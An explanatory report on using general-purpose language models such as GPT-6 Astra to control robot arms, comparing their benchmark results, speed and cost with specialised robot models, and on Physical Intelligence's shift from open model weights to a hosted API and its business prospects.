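A developer can now connect a robot to a general-purpose language model, the kind used to answer questions and write software, instead of renting a model trained to move robots. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, made this a serious option. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promotes the model for computer use, software engineering and science. At the launch, OpenAI also showed 3D models that Astra had made of a house and a car transmission, and roboticists wondered whether a model with such good spatial reasoning could control a robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

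The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm was an SO-101, which costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The first painting had crooked lines. Astra reviewed the camera images after each painting, adjusted where and how hard to press, and produced a very good likeness by the fifth.

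People outside OpenAI soon posted their own experiments. Williams lists Astra slicing cucumbers, solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation and driving a car around a parking lot. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it did the task the same way on the first attempt. This resembles Generalist's physical prompting, but with a model not built for the purpose.

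In early tests on two simple tasks, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, 机器之心 reports. The gap is far too large to be chance, even with so few attempts. The true success rates could plausibly be 76% to 99% for the block and 3% to 30% for the puzzle piece.

Robocurve, a San Francisco company that tests AI models on real robots, found the same weakness in September, possibly in these attempts. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Astra cost $0.94 per run and did better at basic manipulation than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $2.12. Both failed at fine precision. At $0.94 per run, each block successfully placed in the bowl costs about $1. Each puzzle piece successfully placed in its recess would cost $9.40 if those runs cost the same.

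### From a picture to a target position

Astra works in a loop. It receives the camera images and the task, then outputs the gripper's next position or a short program that computes it. Ordinary software moves the arm there. Astra then receives new images, checks whether the block is in the gripper, and either continues or tries again.

The ordinary software relies on *inverse kinematics*, which converts a gripper position into joint angles. Take a flat arm with two segments of lengths L₁ and L₂. To reach a point (x, y), its elbow has to bend by an angle θ given by

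cos θ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂)

If both segments are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm forward and 30 cm up, the right side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. A six-jointed arm needs more algebra, but engineers solved this problem decades ago. The language model therefore only has to locate the block, largely by interpreting pictures, and needs no information about motors.

Anthropic has tested several ways of giving a language model control of a robot. In direct control, the model chooses each action. It can also write a Python program that turns observations into actions while the robot moves, give instructions to a pretrained policy, or train its own policy and deploy it. In the last three methods, a program or policy that runs faster than the language model handles the movement.

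Astra seems to do better when it works from the images. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests at the data company Toloka with a real two-armed robot. Astra had a 90% success rate on the harder of two object-selection tests when it controlled the arms from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When it had to choose among ready-made movements based on text descriptions, its success rate was only 25% on the easier test.

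### Why slow tasks suit a language model

π0.5 computes 50 movements in about a tenth of a second. Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next move, Williams reports. For a block on a table the difference hardly matters, because the block will still be there. Suppose instead that a sleeve slips at 5 cm a second. A robot that reacts within 0.4 seconds finds it 2 cm from where it was, while after a five-second pause it is 25 cm away.

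Some robots can't pause while a model works out the next command. When someone had Astra control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds, according to 机器之心. Anthropic paused its simulator between calls to the model because many direct-control tests would otherwise have failed just from the model's slow reactions. Its results therefore show what a language model could do if it were fast enough.

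Deliberate tasks also leave room for second attempts. If each grasp succeeds with probability p, and a miss leaves the object within reach, the chance of success within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 0.6 chance of success, at least one of three tries will succeed 94% of the time. Retrying works for a block, and for a painting if there is more paper. It doesn't work for an egg that the robot breaks, or for a plug that it bends by pushing at the wrong angle.

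Contact is also difficult, because when a peg touches the edge of a hole, the forces on it change within hundredths of a second, and the camera may not show the gap at all. π0.6 learned to plug in an Ethernet cable in 1.3 seconds. A language model that moves the plug a few millimetres, takes a picture and processes it would need a socket that tolerates a lot of misalignment.

The language model's reasoning is also expensive. Each episode in Toloka's test cost about $5, enough to pay for 100 minutes of Dream-1 at $3 an hour. That is acceptable for a one-off job, since nobody has to record demonstrations, but far too much for Ultra's warehouse robot, which packs an item every 22 seconds.

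### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine a language model with a robot model dates from 2022, when Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job into steps. This approach could be more useful today because both kinds of model have improved. π0.7 loaded an air fryer much better when a person gave it one small instruction at a time, and a language model might be able to give those instructions instead.

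A developer could also divide the job by the kind of movement. In the bracket example, Astra might detect that two brackets in the tray are stuck together and move the gripper to the right place. The fine-tuned π model would then pick up the bracket and lower it into the holder, and Astra would check a photograph of the result. Astra would have to run only two or three times per bracket, while the arm could safely stand still. Toropov suggests similar experiments, using control code written by a language model alongside a policy trained end to end.

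The language model can also help before the robot starts work. Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera images and movement data from real demonstrations, and it reconstructed the scene in a physics simulator, including the camera calibration. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, whether or not such models ever control robots directly. Astra's successful runs might also serve as demonstrations for a π model, though a developer would have to cut out the pauses so that the π model didn't learn them.

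### Independent comparisons

Astra's success rate with the same model was 95% on the blocks and 10% on the puzzle, so a company could make a model look reliable or unreliable by choosing which task to show. Demonstrations also differ in the objects used and the amount of human help, so companies' models shouldn't be ranked by them.

Dream Labs' launch page has a clip from Robocurve, one of the outside sites that tried Dream-1, of a robot standing three bottles upright. The clip comes with no success rate, rival model or cost per attempt, so it can't be compared with Robocurve's figures for Astra and Claude, though Robocurve could provide a fair comparison.

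Several other tests do compare a π model with its rivals. In June, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reported that π0.5 ranked second on an in-house Nvidia benchmark, behind Nvidia's newest model, though DreamZero came second on complex tasks. One advantage of this benchmark, according to the article, is that developers can't submit their own runs. RoboArena ranks many more models, but it has too few evaluators for that many models, so some of its rankings are uncertain.

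Astra briefly led another benchmark, *RoboDojo* (2026), which tests robots in simulation and in the real world. It beat π0.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2. The result is remarkable for a model sold mainly for computer work, but π0.5 was more than a year old by then, and the organisers of such tests can't download the newer π0.7.

The most quoted comparison comes from Nvidia's own study in October. On RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, an agent based on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time and the best specialised model 51.0%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). The agent used Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model write and run code. When Astra generated the actions directly, it succeeded 66.3% of the time, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026). Codex therefore accounted for more than a third of the agent's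 lead, but Astra still outperformed the best specialised model without it.

According to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that his laboratory had switched its robot software to Astra and reached about 99% on all its benchmarks overnight. He may well have been right, but given the figures above, those benchmarks were evidently easier than RoboLab-120.

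RoboColiseum, a simulated test published in October, shows more clearly where each kind of model is strong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and Astra 75.99%, effectively a tie, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models far outscored specialised robot models on instruction following and spatial understanding. But all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

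In one task, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly because it lacked knowledge of how to hold it. When the prompt included an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. Other failures depended on what the surrounding software supplied. Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without the record, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement.

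### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

Both companies released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. Scores were out of 100 and included partial credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7.

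GPT-6.2 Astra performed perfectly at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Nearly all the models failed at loading a dishwasher. Across all of them, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The test included no specialised models, and its laundry task, loading a machine with a simulated humanoid, differs from folding shirts with two real arms, where π models have done some of their best work.

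Playground's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows how fast the language models are improving. If one model is rated D points above another, its odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark are

10^(D/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points above π0, so the odds that it outscores π0 are about 100 to 1. This does not mean it is a hundred times as good. The odds are 50 to 1 for Claude Fable 5.2 and were about 20 to 1 for the leading models before November. Gemini 4 Carbon improved much less on its predecessor, by 70 points.

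On real robots the lead looks less impressive. The best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a test called RoboDojo-RC. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in fees, which works out at roughly three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Playground projects two possible outcomes for late 2027:

| | Now | If the pace since September continues | If the slower two-year pace returns |
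|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks completed | 1 in 10 | About 9 in 10 | About 1 in 4 |
| Time per completed task | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Cost per completed task | $115 | $12 | $46 |

The projected savings come entirely from failing less often. The projections assume that each attempt takes as long and costs as much as it does today, so cheaper or faster language models would increase the savings. The first projection extends three months of progress over a year, so it is quite uncertain.

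### Will general models take over robot control?

OpenAI has reorganised in the expectation that general-purpose language models will control robots. In November it moved its robotics researchers into other teams (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company had previously favoured models that represent how the physical world works, such as video generators, which is also the idea behind Dream-1, but Astra's results made it reconsider. OpenAI says it is not giving up on robots and wants to develop them faster.

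Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movements. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that GPT-7 might fully solve robot intelligence next year, and admitted that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough. 徐 reports that a GPT model got a Unitree robot to change paints and clean brushes without any training by Unitree. Wang makes robot bodies, so a model that anyone could rent to control them would be very good for his business.

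Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything. Shen considers it too slow, poor at reacting to sudden changes and far too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small local model in case the connection failed. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) makes a similar case about delays and connections in factories. Both are right about today's models, but the connection is no reason to prefer the Pi API, which also runs in the cloud. The API's advantage is that a π model responds quickly enough for the arm to keep moving.

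Data is the stronger argument for specialised models. Russ Tedrake of MIT, whom O’Shei cites, notes that companies collect site-specific data on factory floors that general datasets can't reproduce. Web pages can teach a model that a pot has handles, but they are much less likely to teach it how far a particular clip bends before it snaps or how a wet towel slides out of a gripper. People and robots have to record such details, and the π\*0.6 and RL Token results suggest that a robot learns some of them only by practising.

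The specialists may not keep their advantage on precision tasks for long. The leading model's odds on these tasks in Playground's index did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months. The specialists' advantage in fast work with soft or slippery objects looks safer for now, because a language model that must stop to think is poorly suited to such work, however well it understands the scene.

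It is also unclear how general the newest models still are. A language model's coding ability used to predict its robot skill fairly well, but GPT-6.2 Astra's robot score is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points above. Playground believes their makers have started to train them specifically for robots, though it concedes that public results can't confirm this. If it is right, OpenAI and Anthropic will need recordings of robots doing real work, which Physical Intelligence has spent two years collecting.

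## Why Physical Intelligence sells access, and what it may change for the industry

Physical Intelligence gave away its first model in February 2025. Twenty months later, it opened a waitlist for a service that lets developers use its latest model but not download it. The company's stated aim is still to let other businesses build robots on top of its models.

### From a free download to a hosted service

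Physical Intelligence called its 2025 release of π0 an experiment. It had developed the model for its own robots, so it warned developers with other machines that the model "may or may not work for you". The company released it anyway because open language models had led to a burst of new applications and research, and it hoped for the same in robotics. It didn't know how people would use and adapt such a model, and asked them to send feedback by email or through the code-sharing site GitHub.

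Another hope was that users would publish larger datasets. API users instead send their recordings to Physical Intelligence, so the rest of the field may never see them.

A company can learn only a limited amount from developers who download its model. A developer who gives up after a week may not report the problem, and a written complaint doesn't show why the gripper missed. Physical Intelligence learned much more from close partners like Weave and Ultra, which could report how each new model did on their customers' jobs, but every new partner takes up engineers' time.

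In its February 2026 essay, *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence proposed a shared model for robots. An app developer can call an existing language model, but somebody with an idea for a robot has to write controllers, build a system for handling data and train models before starting on the actual job, and several of those steps are unsolved research problems. A shared model would take over much of this work and make it cheaper to try an unusual robot or task. At that point, interested companies still had to contact Physical Intelligence and become partners.

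The API is meant to spare companies from having to solve physical intelligence from scratch. In the launch post, Physical Intelligence argues that construction, surgery and warehouse work each need an entire company, and that the difficulties become insurmountable if each company also has to solve that problem itself. The post adds that Physical Intelligence can't find out what robots could do unless it lets people try the models on many kinds of work.

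The argument about duplicated work is convincing for a company like Almond, whose four employees could not have trained a large robot model. It is less convincing for Chef Robotics, which had enough staff to train its own model and reached a 91.3% success rate on burgers. But Chef's second dish took about as many hours of demonstrations as the first, which may be why it tried the API too.

The argument about learning from use has a weakness, because developers whose robots fail badly in the first week will probably leave. Most of the recordings will then come from jobs the models can nearly do already, and the company would have to study the customers it loses to learn about jobs the models can't yet do.

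### What the company keeps to itself

OpenAI did the same with language models. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then began selling access to the much stronger GPT-3 in 2020 through an API that also started with a waitlist.

Physical Intelligence published π0's weights within four months of presenting the model. It presented π0.6 in November 2025, and eleven months later the API launch post still linked only to π0 and π0.5 as open models. The company still publishes its methods, so a rival can read how π0.7 uses quality labels and memory, but it would need its own recordings and a lot of computing power to train a comparable model.

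Keeping a model's weights private has commercial advantages. Other companies can improve or shrink a published model without paying its maker, as Multiverse did with π0.5. If a model runs only on the provider's computers, the provider can charge for each use and replace the model for everybody at once. But customers can't run it on site, compress it or keep an old version indefinitely.

Hosting protects the model's weights better than its skills, though. Each time a robot completes a job, the customer can record the camera images and the movements the gateway returned. The customer could then use these recordings as demonstrations to train a smaller model of its own. Physical Intelligence did something similar when it trained π0.7 on recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists. It may forbid customers to do this, but the API's terms are not public.

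Hosting also gives the company new costs. Users of the free download pay for their own graphics cards, but Physical Intelligence must provide computers for every API customer's training and for every robot while it works. Sacra doubts that the business will automatically have ordinary software's high profit margins, because the company also pays for research, demonstrations and engineering support for many kinds of hardware.

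### A $20 billion valuation and no revenue

Investors have paid for all this so far. According to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025), the company raised $600 million in November 2025, a round that CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company, led. The table combines figures from Sacra with those Dina reports from Bloomberg:

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
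|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $70 million | Not stated |
| November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion |
| Earlier in 2026 | Not stated | $11.5 billion |
| October 2026, in talks | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion |

Bloomberg reported the latest talks on 27 October, two weeks after the API launch. Two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were discussing whether to lead the round. The round was not final, and neither the company nor the press appears to have announced since that it closed, so the $20 billion is a price under discussion that no investor is known to have paid.

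Bloomberg's sources also said that Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet. Among its partners, however, Ultra describes its robots as revenue-generating, and Weave's robots fold laundry for customers. If the sources are right, Physical Intelligence has so far received test results and data from these partnerships, but no income.

According to the same sources, the beta increased investors' interest in the round. This makes sense even if the beta has no paying users, because an API could one day let a research company charge thousands of customers without sending engineers to each of them, though offering one doesn't prove that customers will pay.

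As a rough estimate, if investors eventually expect the company to be worth ten times its annual revenue, it would need $2 billion a year to justify a $20 billion valuation. At Dream Labs' price of $3 an hour, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year brings in $6,000, so Physical Intelligence would need about 333,000 such robots, or half as many if each worked two shifts a day. The early users in the launch post probably have a few hundred robots between them at most, so the company has to find many more customers, charge much more per hour or sell something besides API access.

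Some investors in Physical Intelligence have also backed or built alternatives. Jeff Bezos has backed Physical Intelligence, and his investment firm has also put money into Generalist, according to Dotson (2026), in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. OpenAI also invested in Physical Intelligence, and its own Astra model can now do some of the same jobs.

### Skild's $100 million

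Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that also sells models for other makers' robots, is the best evidence that customers will pay for robot intelligence. In September it announced an annual revenue run rate of $100 million (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*). A run rate projects current revenue over a full year, so Skild was taking in about $8.3 million a month. It had hundreds of robots working at more than 60 companies, up from eight companies earlier in the year. Investors had valued it at $14 billion in January.

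The figures come from Skild, and they imply a very different business from a cheap API. "Hundreds of robots" means fewer than a thousand, so the average robot would bring in at least $100,000 a year, roughly 17 times what Dream Labs would charge for 2,000 hours. Customers are unlikely to pay that much for inference alone, so the total may include installation, engineering, the robots themselves or contracts for machines that are not running yet. Skild has shown that there is a market for working robot systems, which is encouraging for Physical Intelligence's partners, but this is weaker evidence of demand for a hosted model that customers have to fine-tune and install themselves.

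Skild's president put its 2025 revenue at about $30 million, but the company dates its first commercial deployment to ten months before the September announcement, or around November 2025. Much of that revenue therefore probably came from something other than commercial deployments, such as paid development projects.

Skild's newest model, S1, can't account for much of the revenue either. It launched in August, and Skild plans to deploy it in the real world only by 2027, according to Crow (2026) in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*. Skild has tested it at an Nvidia factory in Houston. S1 learns a task from a single video of a person doing it. Skild reports a 96% success rate on tasks in the training data and 66% on new ones, close to the figures Physical Intelligence gives for π0.7.

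### Robot makers and the permanent fee

Companies that make robots but have no model of their own are the API's most natural customers. The researcher 硅基漫步 told 钛媒体 that many hardware companies don't want to build a team to train one and would rather connect their robot to a leading foreign model to see how much the hardware can do.

Jiabin, the entrepreneur in Singapore, expects robot makers to pay for such tests but not for long-term use. A continuing API fee looks expensive to a business that buys the robot and puts it to work. He thinks the realistic approach is to use a π model to find the hardware's limits and the jobs worth pursuing, then decide how to proceed. If he is right, the API could become popular for testing and still earn little, because a test ends after a few weeks.

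His main reason is that labour is still cheap in many of the places in China where a robot might work. We can use Dream Labs' price to check how much this matters. As illustrative round numbers, we can assume that a worker costs an employer $25 an hour in the United States and $5 in China. We also assume that a $2,000 pair of arms lasts 4,000 hours, which adds 50 cents an hour, and that a local worker helps the robot 8% of the time, as in Weave's reported result.

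| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, 2,000 hours | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Dream-1, 2,000 hours | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Fee, arms and human help, per robot hour | $5.50 | $3.90 |
| Speed at which the robot costs the same as the worker | 22% of the worker's | 78% of the worker's |

A robot that works a third as fast as a person, the fast end of Rivière and Denain's range, needs three hours to do what a person does in one. In the American example, those three hours cost $16.50, well below the worker's $25. In the Chinese example, they cost $11.70, more than twice the worker's $5. A robot a tenth as fast as a person would cost more than the worker in both countries.

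The calculation leaves out demonstrations, installation, repairs and mistakes, all of which would make the robot look worse. Longer working days don't help much, because each extra hour costs another $3.

The fee would have to fall to about 77 cents an hour for the slow robot to match the Chinese worker on cost. That is close to the 75 cents in Koetsier's headline about Dream-1, so the Chinese market is within reach if Dream Labs does offer that price somewhere.

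Whether Physical Intelligence could afford to charge so little depends on how it runs the model. π0.7 needs 38 to 127 ms of an H100's time for each action chunk, so at two chunks a second, one robot uses 8 to 25% of the card. Assuming the card costs $3 an hour and other robots keep it busy the rest of the time, computing costs 23 to 76 cents per robot hour. Generating subgoal images every four seconds would add about $3.75 per robot hour. Physical Intelligence could therefore offer basic control cheaply, but the images behind some of π0.7's best results would cost too much for a job that competes with low wages.

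Physical Intelligence could also avoid the objection by charging once. Sacra suggests that it could sell its model on a small computer that robot makers build into their machines, and collect a royalty for each one instead of a subscription. At Dream Labs' price, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years would cost $30,000 in fees, so even a royalty of several thousand dollars might appeal to customers. The built-in computer would also suit factories that don't want to send images to the cloud. But Physical Intelligence would have to let copies of its model leave its own computers, which it has avoided since π0.5.

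### Companies that sell only models

The API makes it hard for Physical Intelligence's direct competitors to avoid comparison, since any robot maker with access can test a competitor's model against a π model on the same data and machine. 钛媒体 reports that some Chinese model companies are waiting to see how the Pi API sells before opening their own APIs, partly because they worry that customers will use the results to push down prices.

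Chen Xiangyu, the graduate student and former member of a start-up's founding team, expects this to be the end of Chinese teams that have raised money for a robot brain but can't build a good one. 硅基漫步 thinks many Chinese teams have yet to prove that outsiders can reuse their models at all. Several interviewees agree that the industry doesn't need so many companies training the same kind of base model, and they expect the work to concentrate in a few.

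This is plausible, but Physical Intelligence could face the same pressure. Sacra lists the spread of open models and of products from large technology companies as a risk to the company's prices. A customer that finds a free model works almost as well on its robot has little reason to pay for π0.7's successor.

Dexmal, a Chinese rival, expanded its service on 3 November, and Li describes it very favourably. According to Dexmal, robots that use the service to load parcels onto a conveyor handle more than 1,200 items an hour with an overall success rate above 99%. Ultra's robots pack 165 items an hour, but moving a parcel to a belt is much simpler than packing an order. At 1,200 items an hour, a $3 hourly fee would add only a quarter of a cent to the cost of each parcel, so an API fee could be worth paying for fast, repetitive jobs even where wages are low.

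Jiabin expects the next Chinese services to come from cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud. They already rent out computers, host models and bill developers, so robot control would be one more service to sell. They might not need the best model, whereas a specialist like Physical Intelligence needs a model good enough that customers will go to it directly.

### Companies that build both

The API poses little threat at first to a company with its own robot and model. The company can design the hand, the cameras and the model to fit one another, and it pays no outside fee. It also keeps its recordings, which Gashero considers the company's most valuable asset. Sacra says Figure and Tesla take this approach.

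Jiabin thinks their position will weaken over time, because these companies are ahead largely because good parts and good models are hard to buy. For example, he says only a few companies make three-fingered robot hands with seven joints today, but he expects more than a dozen to make them next year. Once hands, motors, sensors and models are for sale, a newcomer can assemble a competitive robot, much as PC makers came to assemble computers from other companies' components.

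The PC comparison also suggests a risk for Physical Intelligence. Intel and Microsoft made the most money in the PC business, and they sold processors and operating systems that customers could not easily replace. Jiabin's forecast assumes that good robot models will be plentiful. If so, companies that build both robots and models will lose their advantage, but buyers will also be able to get models from several suppliers. Physical Intelligence would gain most if its model stayed hard to replace while everything else became easy to buy.

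### How far the language-model comparison goes

Robot companies often compare their progress to OpenAI's, but they disagree about how far along they are. According to *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026), Skild co-founder Abhinav Gupta considers the ChatGPT moment for robots real but expects it to arrive one deployment at a time. *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founder of Psibot, a Shanghai company that builds world models, told an interviewer in July that even the "GPT-2 moment" was two years away. Each has a reason to favor his own timeline, since Skild has robots to sell now and Psibot is asking investors to back a different kind of model.

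The business logic of an API carries over from language models. Training a large model costs the same whether ten customers use it or ten thousand, so sharing one is cheaper than having everyone train their own. The provider can also improve the model for all customers at once. When an experiment costs little, people try ideas that would never have justified hiring a research team. Nobody at Physical Intelligence had to decide, for example, that deburring spacers was worth four days of work.

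The comparison with language models starts to fail because robots' bodies differ. Language-model customers all send and receive text, but robots have no common format for movement. Dream Labs has tried to create one. As 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* ("A former Nvidia team cracks open robotics' chicken-and-egg problem"), the company's Dream-1 model outputs where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close, and software on the robot works out the joint angles. But the model doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail when an obstacle is in the way or a joint reaches its limit. Even fine-tuning doesn't always fix a poor match between model and robot. Li notes that in Dream Labs' simulated tests, it improved instruction following on most robots but not all.

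The work at the customer's site has no real counterpart either. Li gives the example of putting eggs in a tray. A model may already be able to grip and place an egg, but on site the egg slips, or somebody nudges the tray, and the robot has to adjust and carry on. Somebody has to notice these cases and record how to recover from them. Li argues that telling customers to collect more data helps little at this stage, because they need to know which data to collect. Li also argues that robot APIs will differ most in how well they help with this. A provider that gives every customer good advice will need many more engineers than a language-model provider with the same number of users.

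Then the customer has to decide whether the robot is good enough. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time needs 299 successes in a row, and a single failure means more testing. A developer can send 299 test questions to a language model in a few minutes. Ultra's robot, at 22 seconds an item, would need almost two hours, and a robot that takes ten minutes per kitchen would need about 50 hours.

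Chinese customers in particular are used to paying for a finished project after it passes such a test, according to 钛媒体. An API provider charges for the attempts, so an intermediary has to promise the result and bear the loss when the robot falls short. Companies like Ultra and Formic do this, and it may be why Skild earns so much more per robot than Dream Labs charges.

A developer can often switch an app from one language model to another by changing a few lines of code and testing again, but a robot company would have to train a new model before testing it. Its demonstrations are fairly portable, though, since Dexmal accepts recordings in the LeRobot format, which openpi also uses. Customers who keep copies of everything they upload can therefore leave more easily than they might expect with a hosted service.

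Chen prefers to compare Physical Intelligence with Momenta, a Chinese company that makes no cars but sells its self-driving system to several carmakers. This comparison fits better in some ways, since Momenta's software also has to control different machines in the physical world. But a carmaker can adapt the software to one model of car and spread the cost over 100,000 sales. Physical Intelligence's early users have machines as different as a wheel loader and a burger robot, and many of these users have only a handful of machines to spread that cost over.
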